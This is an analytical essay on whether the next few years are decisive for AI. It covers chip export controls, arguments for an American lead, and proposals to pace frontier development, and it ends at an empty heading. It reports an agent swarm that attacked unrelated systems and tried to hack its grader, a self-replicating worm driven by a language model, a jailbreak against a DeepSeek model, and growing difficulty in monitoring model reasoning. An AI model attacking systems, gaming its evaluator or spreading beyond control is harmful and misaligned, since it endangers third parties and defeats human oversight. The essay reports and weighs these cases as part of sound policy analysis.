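# Are the Next Few Years a Critical Period for AI? The Arguments and Their Policy Consequences

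## What it would mean for the next few years to be critical

Many people who build, fund or regulate artificial intelligence believe that developments in the field between now and about 2030 will matter far more than later ones. Others expect AI to change the world over decades, much as electricity did, without any short period deciding the outcome. Governments have to make policy before the two camps agree, and they already act on one view or the other, most visibly when they decide which computer chips their companies may sell abroad.

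On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would let Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China. The announcement reversed a policy of export controls, which are government rules that ban or require a license for selling chips, chipmaking machines or computing services to certain buyers abroad. "This decision is nuts," said Jake Sullivan, President Biden's former national security adviser. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen …* (2026) quotes the remark but defends the sale, provided that superintelligence, an AI far more capable than the best humans at almost every cognitive task, is not imminent. If it were imminent and only American chips could produce it, blocking sales might get American firms there first and give the country a permanent advantage. If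 it is far off, blocking sales mostly gives Chinese suppliers the high end of the world's largest chip market.

Sullivan agrees that the answer depends on the path of AI progress. *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Sullivan and Feldman, 2026) argues that every confident AI policy rests on hidden assumptions, and it first asks whether progress will accelerate toward superintelligence or level off for a long while. The two sides therefore share most of their logic but disagree about which will happen. Brookings held in February 2026 that progress seemed to have hit a wall. But by October, according to 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, a frequently updated article from a careers charity, the length of coding and cybersecurity tasks that AI could complete was doubling every four months, and AI had just solved hundreds of important mathematical problems. Progress had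 not hit a wall, though that alone does not mean superintelligence is near.

The H200 dispute, too, was about more than timelines. Trump approved the sale after concluding that the Chinese firm Huawei already offered comparable systems, according to the one unnamed insider behind Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei’s AI Gains* (2025). Some critics of the sale were worried about a date nearer than the arrival of superintelligence. Michael Horowitz, one of three experts in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Consequences of Exporting Nvidia’s H200 Chips to China*, expects a long contest for AI markets but says military competition could peak sooner, since many American commanders believe China wants the capacity to invade Taiwan by 2027.

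### How models improve, and what they might become

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. The companies best known for making them are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A model is a large network of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In training, engineers feed the network data, grade its output against a reference, adjust the parameters in the direction that should improve the grade, and repeat this over trillions of pieces of data. Training and running models both take computing power, or compute, which comes mostly from specialised chips. TSMC, a company in Taiwan, manufactures all the leading ones.

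Scaling means improving models by using more compute and data. Companies invest enormous sums in it because each tenfold increase in training compute has brought a steady improvement across many tests. People call such trends "scaling laws", but they are regularities in past data and may not continue. 80,000 Hours puts the growth in training compute at about fourfold a year and estimates that better algorithms make each unit of compute about three times as effective each year. Together, these increase "effective" compute roughly twelvefold a year. Since 2024 companies have also relied heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and training strengthens the reasoning that led to correct ones. This works very well for mathematics and code. The two camps disagree about how well it works for business strategy, where nobody can quickly tell whether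 an answer was good.

AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly the full range of human cognitive work. Superintelligence is AI more capable than that. Neither term has a precise threshold, so two people who give different dates for AGI may partly be using different definitions. 80,000 Hours, for instance, requires a system to be better than humans at almost all cognitive tasks, not just to match them.

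The time between AGI and superintelligence could be short if recursive self-improvement takes hold, a loop in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does the research faster. 80,000 Hours thinks such a loop could fit three to five years of progress into less than one. We can't infer from this how soon the effects would reach a hospital or a tax office, because diffusion, the spread of a technology into everyday use by firms, governments and people, has its own pace. Williams (2026) points out in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that electricity and the internet took decades to change how people live. A laboratory could in principle have a superintelligent model while most offices still used five-year-old software.

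### Three conditions

The claim that the next few years are critical combines three claims. The first, speed, is that large gains in AI capability are likely by about 2030. The second, permanence, is that the results of those gains will be hard to undo. The third, leverage, is that action now does more than the same action would later. The period is critical only if all three are true, but people often argue for one and assume the others.

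The best-known argument for speed is based on growth in compute and the research workforce. Both have been growing very fast, and 80,000 Hours expects both to run into limits around 2028 to 2032. Either AI becomes good enough by then to fund its own growth and help with its own research, or progress slows. 80,000 Hours calls the years to 2030 "crucial" for this reason, but the argument only shows that a breakthrough is likelier in these years than in later ones, not that the results would last or that anyone could steer them. Absent a major pause, 80,000 Hours roughly estimates a 40% chance of transformative AI in the next few years, a 30% chance of a slower path that gets there before 2036, and a 30% chance of everything else. It warns that these estimates can shift by 25 percentage points depending on the day.

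Someone can expect AI to advance quickly without expecting the leader's advantage to last. An official might, for example, expect superintelligence in 2029 but think that rivals would copy it within months, either by stealing the model or by distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs to copy much of its ability cheaply. To that official, a lead would be valuable only for a short time. Sullivan and Feldman treat this scenario as one of eight possible worlds and conclude that in that case the United States should put less effort into containing China and more into hardening its own defences. Conversely, Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, does not assume that superintelligence will arrive, but warns that if advanced models can be put to work on AI development, second-tier countries may never catch up.

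Of the outcomes that might be permanent, strategists discuss a lead in AI most, but a loss of human control over AI systems or a seizure of power by a small group could be just as hard to reverse. The easy copying that makes a lead temporary also makes the spread of a dangerous capability permanent, because nobody can recall a stolen model once enough people have it.

Leverage gets the least attention. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, holds that the size of the risk from AI isn't fixed but depends on choices by the people who build it and the societies that govern it (Amodei 2026). Leverage requires this, but it doesn't show that a choice in 2026 matters more than one in 2036.

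The most careful attempt to fill the gap is Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. It separates the probability of a scenario from what effort could achieve if that scenario came true. The value of preparing for a scenario is then roughly the product of the two. The note compares three dates for the full automation of AI research: the end of 2027, of 2035 and of 2045. For work against AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from people, what effort achieves is itself a product:

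*reduction in the probability of takeover × value of the future if no takeover happens*

Forethought estimates that the second factor is 30% to 50% higher in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one, mainly because a very fast transition makes it more likely that a few people end up with most of the power. At the upper figure, someone who could cut the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would have to cut it by 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario to do as much good. Forethought finds it plausible that experienced researchers, who can start work tomorrow, could reduce the risk by at least that much more there. For donors, it leans towards the 2035 scenario, because new projects could hardly absorb tens of billions of dollars in the time the 2027 scenario allows. It thinks efforts to improve the future in ways other than preventing takeover have the most leverage if automated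 AI research is more than ten years away.

These percentages are guesses from what Forethought calls a rough research note, and the method is more useful than the numbers. But they show that someone can expect AGI very soon, believe its effects will be irreversible, and still doubt that now is when their effort matters most.

### Three positions

The public argument has settled around three positions. One is that the United States and its allies should secure a lead before powerful AI arrives. Another is that developers should slow down while they still can. The third expects gradual change and distrusts emergency measures. In outline they answer the three conditions like this:

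| Position | Speed: large gains by about 2030? | Permanence: results hard to undo? | Leverage: does action now do more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure a lead | Yes | Yes, whoever is ahead may stay ahead | Yes, while the US still controls the best chips |
| Slow down | Yes | Yes, above all a loss of human control | Yes, before AI research runs itself |
| Gradual change | Doubtful, or in models but not in daily life | Mostly no, societies can correct course | Mostly no, steady work over decades counts as much |

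The top two rows are nearly the same, even though the people who hold these positions recommend opposite policies. A hostile summary of the first position in *The twilight of tech unilateralism* helps explain why. It reduces the thinking in Washington to four claims: AGI is close, whoever reaches it first will probably win, America's great advantage is its control of chips, and competition with China matters most. The first three correspond to speed, permanence and leverage. The fourth is a judgement about priorities, which no forecast about AI could settle. People who accept the conditions but fear losing control of AI more than they fear China hold the second position.

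Some people support both strict chip controls and slower AI development. *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*, a briefing from the International Center for Law & Economics, presents Amodei as a leading advocate of strict chip controls, which he supports on the ground that extremely powerful AI could emerge by 2026 or 2027. In September 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for slower gains in capability so that work on preventing the risks could keep up. These positions are consistent because Amodei worries both about authoritarian governments getting the technology and about companies building it recklessly, and he regards both as dangers of the same few years.

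The position in the bottom row is more qualified than a table can show. Williams, who leans toward it, agrees with those who expect superintelligence soon about where AI is heading, but doubts that the change will be as fast or as large as they expect. Williams also thinks the chance that they are right should weigh heavily in collective decisions.

### Who has made the claim, and who has disputed it

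"For" marks people who have argued that AGI is close or that the coming years are decisive; "against" marks those who have disputed it.

- June 2024: Leopold Aschenbrenner (for)
- January 2025: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind (for)
- April 2025: Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues (for); Ege Erdil, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (against)
- December 2025: Dwarkesh Patel (against)
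- January 2026: Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (for)
- February 2026: Brookings (against)
- June 2026: Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, and Hassabis (for)
- July 2026: Altman (for)
- September 2026: Amodei (for); Karpf, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (against Amodei's plan for the industry, more than against the claim)
- October 2026: 80,000 Hours (for)
- November 2026: Amodei (for); Williams (against, on speed and scale)

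### Why a date does not settle how urgent action is

The urgency of an action depends on how long it takes to have its effect, compared with the time left before powerful AI arrives. A timeline, meaning a person's estimate of when AI will reach a stated level of ability, is therefore not enough to determine urgency. A measure that needs five years is pressing if powerful AI is six years away, can wait if it is thirty years away, and would take effect too late if it is two years away.

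Even if timelines are long, there is therefore plenty to do today, most clearly on chip supply. TSMC can add capacity only as fast as it can build factories and fill them with lithography machines, which print the circuits. Only one company, ASML, makes the most advanced machines, and 80,000 Hours thinks that even at maximum output it might support growth in world chip production of only about 20% a year from 2029. Power plants also take a long time to build. A country that wants much more compute in the mid-2030s has to start building well before then.

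Law is not much quicker. The United States restricted chip sales to China in October 2022 and expanded the rules in 2023 and 2024. It added another rule in January 2025, repealed it in May, and changed its policy on the H200 chip in December. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-creature from *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello to another tree.

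A long timeline can even make a present decision more pressing, while favouring the opposite choice. ICLE argues that if transformative AI is a decade or more away, China has time to build its own chip industry, and export controls imposed today would speed that up while costing American firms sales. Someone who expects AGI in 2040 may therefore feel as strongly about an export licence in 2026 as someone who expects AGI in 2028, but want the opposite ruling.

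The problem with short timelines is that it may be too late for many efforts to help. There are good reasons to focus on them, and Forethought lists the usual ones: fewer people are prepared for advanced AI to arrive early, and the risk of takeover is higher if it does. Yet in its 2027 scenario, governments have made no major investment in safety research, there is no binding international agreement, and the people who care most about the problem have money they cannot usefully spend in time. A law that takes effect in 2029 or a student who finishes a doctorate in 2031 would come too late. Only measures that can start at once would help, such as a ruling on export licences, a company's decision to delay a training run, or detailed plans for using existing safety techniques.

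Most people who have thought about this assign probabilities to a range of dates, which changes expected-value calculations less than one might think. On 80,000 Hours' rough odds, a project that would come too late in the fast scenario but achieve its full value in every other keeps 60% of its expected value. If it was more than twice as good as the next-best project before that reduction, it would still be the better choice.

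## The case for securing a lead before powerful AI arrives

The American government already describes its AI policy as a race. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 has the title "Winning the Race", and President Trump has shortened the idea to "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", a line that Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung quote critically in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026). The slogan leaves out the reasoning. At its strongest, the case that democracies must be well ahead when powerful AI arrives has four steps:

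1. Powerful AI is close. Within a few years AI systems will probably match the best scientists and engineers, and companies will run millions of copies of them.
2. Being first brings power. A government with such systems can put them to work on weapons, hacking, spying and industry at the same time, so a modest lead in AI becomes a huge lead in everything that depends on research.
3. A clear lead leaves room for safety. A developer whose rival is two months behind can't stop to check whether a new model is under control. A developer whose rival is two years behind can.
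4. Decisions made now will widen the lead or lose it. Democracies have the best chips and the best models, but they can still sell the chips or let someone steal the models.

The conclusion also depends on the premise that an elected government would do less harm with this power than the Chinese Communist Party would. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that an American could skip this premise and argue from national self-interest alone. A Brazilian would still need the premise to reach the same conclusion.

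### Aschenbrenner's argument

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an early and full case for this view in his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He uses the 1991 Gulf War to show what a technological lead can do in war. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, which was well dug in and at least as large as the US-led coalition's. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes this difference to the coalition's 20- to 30-year lead in technology, which included guided munitions, better sensors and early stealth aircraft.

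He argues that superintelligence could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At that pace, each year of lead in AI is worth more than ten years of ordinary progress, so two or three years would match the coalition's advantage over Iraq. He thinks such a lead would overcome even nuclear weapons. Better sensors would find submarines and mobile launchers, tiny drones would sabotage them, and robot factories would produce thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile. If AI improves itself fast enough, a lead of a few months might be enough.

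The Gulf War is weaker evidence than it looks, because the coalition already had its better weapons in the desert, whereas a lead in AI research would still have to be turned into military power. Aschenbrenner answers that robots would build the weapons quickly, and that a superhuman hacker could disable an army without any factories. He faces serious opposition on nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that nuclear powers could take countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. They suspect that nobody can settle the point, and liken anyone who attempts it to a gorilla wondering how humans might defeat it.

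Aschenbrenner expects the danger from AI itself to peak during the intelligence explosion, the burst of progress that recursive self-improvement would bring. A government might then want to stop for six months, or move much of its compute from making models stronger to making them controllable. It can do this only if its lead gives it months to spare. He calls this "cashing in" part of the lead, and says that a two-month lead would leave "no margin at all for safety".

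Aschenbrenner thinks a treaty with China to slow down AI development would be too easy to break. When the superpowers cut their nuclear arsenals in the 1980s, each kept thousands of warheads, so a crash programme by the other side would not have left it defenceless. But if a few months' lead in AI is decisive, one side could overpower the other by running a secret programme. He therefore wants the United States to secure a lead first and offer a deal once China can see that it will lose. The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and offer to share the peaceful benefits of AI, in return for safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology.

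### Anthropic's two scenarios

Two years later, Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (14 May 2026) made a similar but more cautious case. It describes two versions of 2028, by which time the company expects transformative AI to have arrived. In one, the United States has tightened its chip controls, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, with the lead growing. When an American lab makes a breakthrough in 2028, China does not match it until 2029 or 2030, and democracies use the interval to set the rules. In the other, the United States has left loopholes open or loosened the controls, and Chinese models are only months behind. China puts AI to use faster than the United States does, sells cheap systems across the developing world and hacks into infrastructure abroad.

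Anthropic thinks "it may be possible to lock in" the longer lead if the United States and its allies act now against chip smuggling, Chinese use of foreign data centres, and distillation. It gives no calculation for the 12 to 24 months, but it does explain how compute would produce a lead. More compute lets a lab run more experiments and find better algorithms, and better models then help build their successors. Anthropic says Chinese labs have the talent, energy and data they need but lack chips and money.

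Aschenbrenner, by contrast, expected China to make good enough chips at home, build power plants faster than America, and steal algorithms from poorly secured American labs. He thought the most urgent job was to secure the labs, while Anthropic thinks it is to keep compute away from China. People can accept all four steps of the argument and still disagree about which decision matters.

The paper's best evidence is a model that already exists. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, which can find software vulnerabilities by itself and combine them into attacks. With its help, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese lab had built such a model first, the Chinese Communist Party would have had first access to a tool for breaking into American infrastructure. This argument assumes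 only a lead of some months in one dangerous skill, not superintelligence.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who studies how technologies spread, sees "some validity" in this point, because Chinese rules may oblige labs to report such vulnerabilities to the state. But in *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an issue of his newsletter ChinAI, he doubts that AI will help attackers more than defenders. He also rejects Anthropic's claim that armies could field new AI capabilities in weeks. He found that electricity took decades to change armies and mattered most in communications, transport and logistics. If he is right, a 12-to-24-month lead in models could end before most of the military benefit arrived.

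Anthropic describes four fronts on which the two countries compete: intelligence, meaning who has the most capable models; domestic adoption; global distribution, meaning whose AI the world economy runs on; and resilience, the ability to stay politically stable while the economy changes. It ranks intelligence first but admits that China could come out ahead with weaker models if it used them better and sold them more widely. It also warns that the word "race" can give "the false impression that there is a finish line", and expects a continuing contest. A continuing contest is compatible with locking in a lead only if AI progress speeds up further progress, so that whoever is ahead keeps gaining.

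Anthropic and Aschenbrenner give much the same reason why it matters who leads. Dictators have always needed people to carry out surveillance and arrests, and AI may do that work instead. Aschenbrenner adds that a robotic army and police force that obeyed one leader would end the risk of coups and revolts. Ding also worries about surveillance, but thinks it is a big leap from China keeping pace in AI to repression taking hold around the world. The argument reminds him of people who once expected the internet to make countries democratic.

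### The argument for a sprint

In *Nvidia's China saga shows why America should sprint on AI*, a Newsweek article of 13 November, Croucher (2026) draws a bolder conclusion from the same steps. If AI has begun to help build its successors, the country with more compute can use that advantage to pull further ahead, and every chip that slips through to China does more damage to America's lead than it used to. Croucher therefore argues that America should build faster at home and guard its chips, while using the larger lead to allow more time for safety.

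Guarding chips and building faster could both lengthen America's lead, but only guarding chips would give researchers more time overall for safety work. Suppose, for illustration, that the United States would reach a dangerous level of AI in January 2029 and China a year later. Better-guarded chips might delay China until July 2030, giving the United States six more months to pause development and work on safety. Building faster might instead bring the American date forward to July 2028. The lead would also be 18 months, but if the United States used all of it for safety work, it would still have to resume development in January 2030. Researchers would have six more months to study a dangerous model but six fewer to prepare for it. If Chinese labs also sped up by stealing or imitating American advances, building faster would add less to the lead.

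Official statements often leave out the safety step. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as saying that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how well what an AI system pursues matches what people want from it. *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN* (Stan, 2026) reports that Trump vowed in September to encourage the technology rather than rein it in. When Amodei called for slower progress that month, Leavy (2026) sided with Trump in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Aschenbrenner and Anthropic want a lead partly so that America can be careful without falling behind, but that reason doesn't apply to a government that never intends to slow down.

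### A race that makes itself necessary

The law professors Arbel and Tokson think that talk of a race helps create one. Each country's investment looks aggressive to the other, which invests more in response, and both end up less secure. Scholars of international relations call this a security dilemma. In *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*, Liu and Widder (2026) describe this cycle in the reactions to R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained on Nvidia chips with reduced specifications. American officials took its success as a sign that US export controls had gaps and needed tightening. Chinese state media took it as proof that the controls had failed and that sanctions push Chinese firms to innovate on their own.

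Anthropic's paper had a similar reception. In *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026), the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily complained that the company had advised Washington to hold China back instead of calling for dialogue. The state-backed Global Times called even Amodei's later proposal to slow the whole frontier a "Cold War playbook", according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026).

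Aschenbrenner would reply that Beijing will notice AI without American speeches, because soaring revenues and trillion-dollar computing clusters will be hard to miss. A blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher, translated in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026), gives this some support. Liu felt he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race" because other companies would build the models anyway. Anthropic also replies that a race is dangerous when it is close, because companies skip tests and governments are afraid to regulate, and that a large lead would prevent this.

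These replies work fairly well against the claim that talk causes the race, but less well against the worry about war. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue that racing is self-defeating on its own premises, because if superintelligence would give one country a decisive advantage, its rivals have a reason to attack before it gets there. Aschenbrenner concedes that the incentives for a first strike will at first be "tremendous", and hopes that his offer of a deal would calm things down. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either government attacking a nuclear power over something that its leaders regard as science fiction, but they think an attack becomes more likely once an intelligence explosion is plainly under way. The risk of war would therefore be greatest when the case for racing was most convincing.

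### Interested parties

Anthropic competes with the Chinese labs that its proposals would hold back. In *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder*, Mueller describes the frontier labs backing tighter export controls as seeking protection from competition. Ding observes that many of the people best placed to criticise Anthropic's paper now work for the company or hope to.

The other side has interests too. Nvidia wants to sell chips to China, and Brands (2026), in *Nvidia's power is distorting America's AI strategy*, thinks its influence is skewing national policy. These interests don't make either side's arguments false, but they are a reason to separate claims that outsiders can check from those that rest on a company's word. When American government testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards on one of DeepSeek's models, it complied with 94% of openly malicious requests,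 against 8% for American models. So the claim that at least one leading Chinese lab was less careful doesn't depend on trusting Anthropic. The 12-to-24-month lead and the arrival of transformative AI by 2028, however, are Anthropic's judgements. Ding points out that in January 2025 Amodei forecast its arrival a year or two earlier than that.

### Decisive power in anyone's hands

Aschenbrenner himself fears what a winner might do, because superintelligence would let its owners crush dissent and impose their plan on everyone else. He thinks anyone would find that temptation hard to resist. Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told the podcast host Robert Wiblin in September 2025 that people who want to concentrate AI development for safety's sake overlook the long history of unchecked power. Arbel and Tokson say a lasting military victory would mean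 conquering China, permanently monitoring it after destroying its ability to do AI research, or threatening it with annihilation until it submitted.

Supporters reply that if somebody is going to hold this much power, an elected government would be better than a one-party state. Aschenbrenner makes the argument more modestly than most. He favours democracy because he doesn't know what the right values are and wants people to be able to correct their mistakes.

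But the lead of about two years that he wants for safety is also, by his own account, long enough for "complete dominance". Anthropic's range of 12 to 24 months extends to the same length. On his assumptions, nobody can have the safety margin without the power to dominate, so he needs to explain what would restrain the winner. He offers the American constitution and a promise of noninterference that China would have to take on trust. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how China would react to an overwhelming American advantage, and why anyone assumes that the United States would still control an AI that powerful.

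In practice, the distinction between democracies and autocracies has also been flexible. Toner notes that OpenAI called its data-centre deal with the United Arab Emirates "rooted in democratic values", though the country scores 18 out of 100 on Freedom House's democracy index.

### What China is aiming at

A race to powerful AI requires a rival, and many observers think Beijing is pursuing something else. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) describes officials who want to spread AI through every level of the economy in forms they can monitor and steer. In *China Is Running a Different AI Race*, Osaji (2026) sees a strategy of cheap, exportable, open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, based on the theory that the dominant power may not be the one with the strongest model. In September 2025 Toner saw little sign that China's leaders expected AGI soon, and a year later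 Rendall and colleagues still thought China did not seem determined to race to superintelligence.

The picture has since become less clear. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that the Chinese company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". In the same month *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that AI could threaten human survival in an intelligence explosion, though it didn't call for slowing down. jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously but not superintelligence. The labs are moving towards research that worries people in Washington, and the Party has shown that it knows the danger, but neither fact shows that the state has a programme to reach superintelligence first.

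Supporters of a lead can reasonably answer that intentions can change faster than anyone can build a lead. Aschenbrenner admits he doesn't know what the Party intends, but expects it to mobilise once the stakes are obvious. Anthropic would add that wide adoption could bring China an advantage, though Ding also doubts this, since Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate. The best answer is that export controls may explain some of what looks like a lack of interest in racing. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes the Chinese focus on other kinds of progress both to government policy and to constraints on the industry, and a shortage of chips may be one of those constraints.

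Even so, China's aims affect how urgent a race is and how damaging a provocation would be. After meeting Xi Jinping in November 2026, Trump said the two had agreed to "joint guardrails" for AI. China's record of the meeting adds little detail, so it is too early to say that Aschenbrenner was wrong about treaties. In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) complains about intelligent people in the AI industry who say they're no experts on China and then defend an American strategy that depends on what China will do.

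### What a critic has to deny

The argument depends most on its second step, that a government a year or two ahead in AI gains power its rivals can't offset. The argument would only be postponed if powerful AI arrived after 2028, but much more of it would fail if a lead brought no such power. Being overtaken would then be unpleasant but bearable, and a country could pause for safety work without a two-year lead, though its companies would still feel commercial pressure.

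A critic therefore has to argue either that a lead wouldn't be decisive or that pursuing a decisive lead is still worse than not trying. Fearon takes the first approach by citing nuclear weapons, Ding by citing the speed of military adoption, and Arbel and Tokson by arguing that AI knowledge leaks too quickly. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take the second, and grant the main assumptions of those who favor racing, including that China is racing or soon will be. It isn't enough to show that Anthropic would profit or that Beijing currently has other priorities.

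Even a successful critique would not show that a lead is worthless, as the Mythos example makes clear. Arbel and Tokson are hostile to racing, but they think American superiority in AI is beneficial on the margin and would support it with investment in chips and power generation. They deny that this benefit justifies overriding the ordinary cost-benefit analysis that governments apply to drugs, chemicals and cars.

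## The case for slowing down before AI research runs itself

Supporters of an American lead want it partly so that their side can slow down at the dangerous moment without falling behind. Other people expect the same moment but want to start slowing down now. They mainly fear that humans will lose control of AI systems, which an American laboratory could cause as easily as a Chinese one. Their remedy, which they call pacing, is to limit how fast frontier models improve without stopping development.

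### Why the time just before matters most

The argument begins with AI taking over AI research. In September 2026 Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because models were helping to build their successors. In November he described recursive self-improvement as a range. At one end, companies have for years used models to speed up calculations on their chips and to write code that filters training data. At the other, a model would build its successor, and the successor would build the next one, with no human taking part or understanding the result. He says AI can't do that yet but may be able to soon.

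Research on understanding and aligning models would then have to keep up. AI may speed up that work less than it speeds up other AI research, because a laboratory can quickly check whether a change made a model better at coding but has no comparable test of how a model would behave once it had real power. One way companies monitor models now is by reading the reasoning the models write out as they work. This has already become harder with OpenAI's Astra-class models, according to *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter from Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed.

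Mistakes would also become harder to reverse. Amodei describes an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, including those of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Some agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and the swarm tried to hack the program grading it. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He gives no calculation for the timeline or the damage estimate.

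Some experimental evidence suggests that a hostile AI would be hard to shut down once it was loose. In *Import AI 467*, Clark describes a prototype computer worm that runs an open-weight model on the machines it infects. In tests it found a weakness about 80% of the time, exploited about 53% of those weaknesses, and copied itself in 88% of the cases where it got in, for an overall success rate of about 37%. Because each copy runs on stolen computing power, no company can stop the worm by closing an account. But its designers built it to spread and gave it ready-made tools for copying itself, so we can learn little from the experiment about how likely a company's own model is to become hostile and get loose.

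Amodei thinks that calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense, because the models of the day couldn't deceive anyone or carry out attacks, and studying them to learn about alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models do show the behaviour that researchers need to understand, but later ones may change too fast for anyone to study properly. An extra month is therefore most useful while models show this behaviour and people still control the pace of development.

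If this is right, it explains why slowing down in the next few years would have more effect than slowing down later, which most arguments about the period leave out. But nobody knows exactly when AI research will begin to run itself, so a government that waited for the best moment to slow down could easily miss it, especially if it first had to work out how.

### A request for brakes

In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement asking the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Its 1,171 signers include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta and Thinking Machines. They say the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow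 faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They also say that no company or country wants to slow down alone, and that the tools for a coordinated slowdown don't exist.

This is a request for the option to slow down, and a person could sign it while hoping never to use that option. Some signers go further in their personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI compares an intelligence explosion to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and says that survival requires coordinating to slow the race. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wants laboratories to start designing the mechanisms before the government gets involved. Clark, who co-founded Anthropic and also signed, describes the situation as a collective action problem in which each party might prefer that everyone slow down but still refuse to go first.

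The signatures are better evidence of what insiders fear than of what will happen. The signers see models before the public does, and many are paid to make models more capable, so they have little obvious reason to exaggerate the case for slowing down. But "could be close" is vague enough that they could still disagree widely about dates.

### A year or two, or many years

Amodei's September essay turned the request into a three-step plan. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators, such as the research group METR, roughly the access an employee has. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress. Democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. He thinks that even "an extra year or two" of alignment research before models reach critical levels of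 capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

In November Amodei outlined legislation based on five principles, including a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. A company that trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait before using it to improve later models. He suggested a wait of 60 to 90 days at first, which a government agency could lengthen substantially.

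The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied the next day in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026). It welcomes the outside evaluators, the mandatory testing and the waiting period, but disagrees with Amodei about how much time the world needs. Amodei says that with the right choices the risks can become "very small", and he seems to think that slowing down within the United States could be enough. The group thinks the world needs many years. It doesn't believe that researchers are a year or two from knowing how to align a superintelligence, even with AI helping them, and it calls the companies' plans for such help "nebulous".

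Most of its other disagreements follow from that one. A slowdown lasting many years would probably require China's agreement, because America's lead is much shorter than that. The group wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks fail and the Chinese Communist Party seems determined to race anyway, the group wants America to resume as slowly as it can without losing the race, while trying to slow China down. Amodei calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", and he wants to pursue an agreement with China alongside export controls.

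They also disagree about what to limit. Amodei would block the training or release of models that pass certain capability thresholds unless safety has improved to match. The AI Futures Project prefers a cap on the compute that companies may use for AI research. Amodei's method would require a regulator to judge whether a model was safe enough, and Lifland thinks those judgements would be contested because the science of risk assessment is too immature. Compute is easier to measure, but a cap would also hold back a company whose safety work was excellent.

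Both positions are conditional. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, and the AI Futures Project would resume development if China refused a deal. They disagree mostly about how hard alignment is, and neither estimate rests on a measurement. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts that careful work will be enough without arguing for it. The AI Futures Project's estimate of "many years" is also a judgement. The two possible errors have very different consequences, however. If the AI Futures Project is wrong, people wait years longer than necessary for the benefits of AI, whereas if Amodei is wrong, a slowdown of a year or two ends before anyone knows how to control the AI systems that follow.

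### What six weeks buys

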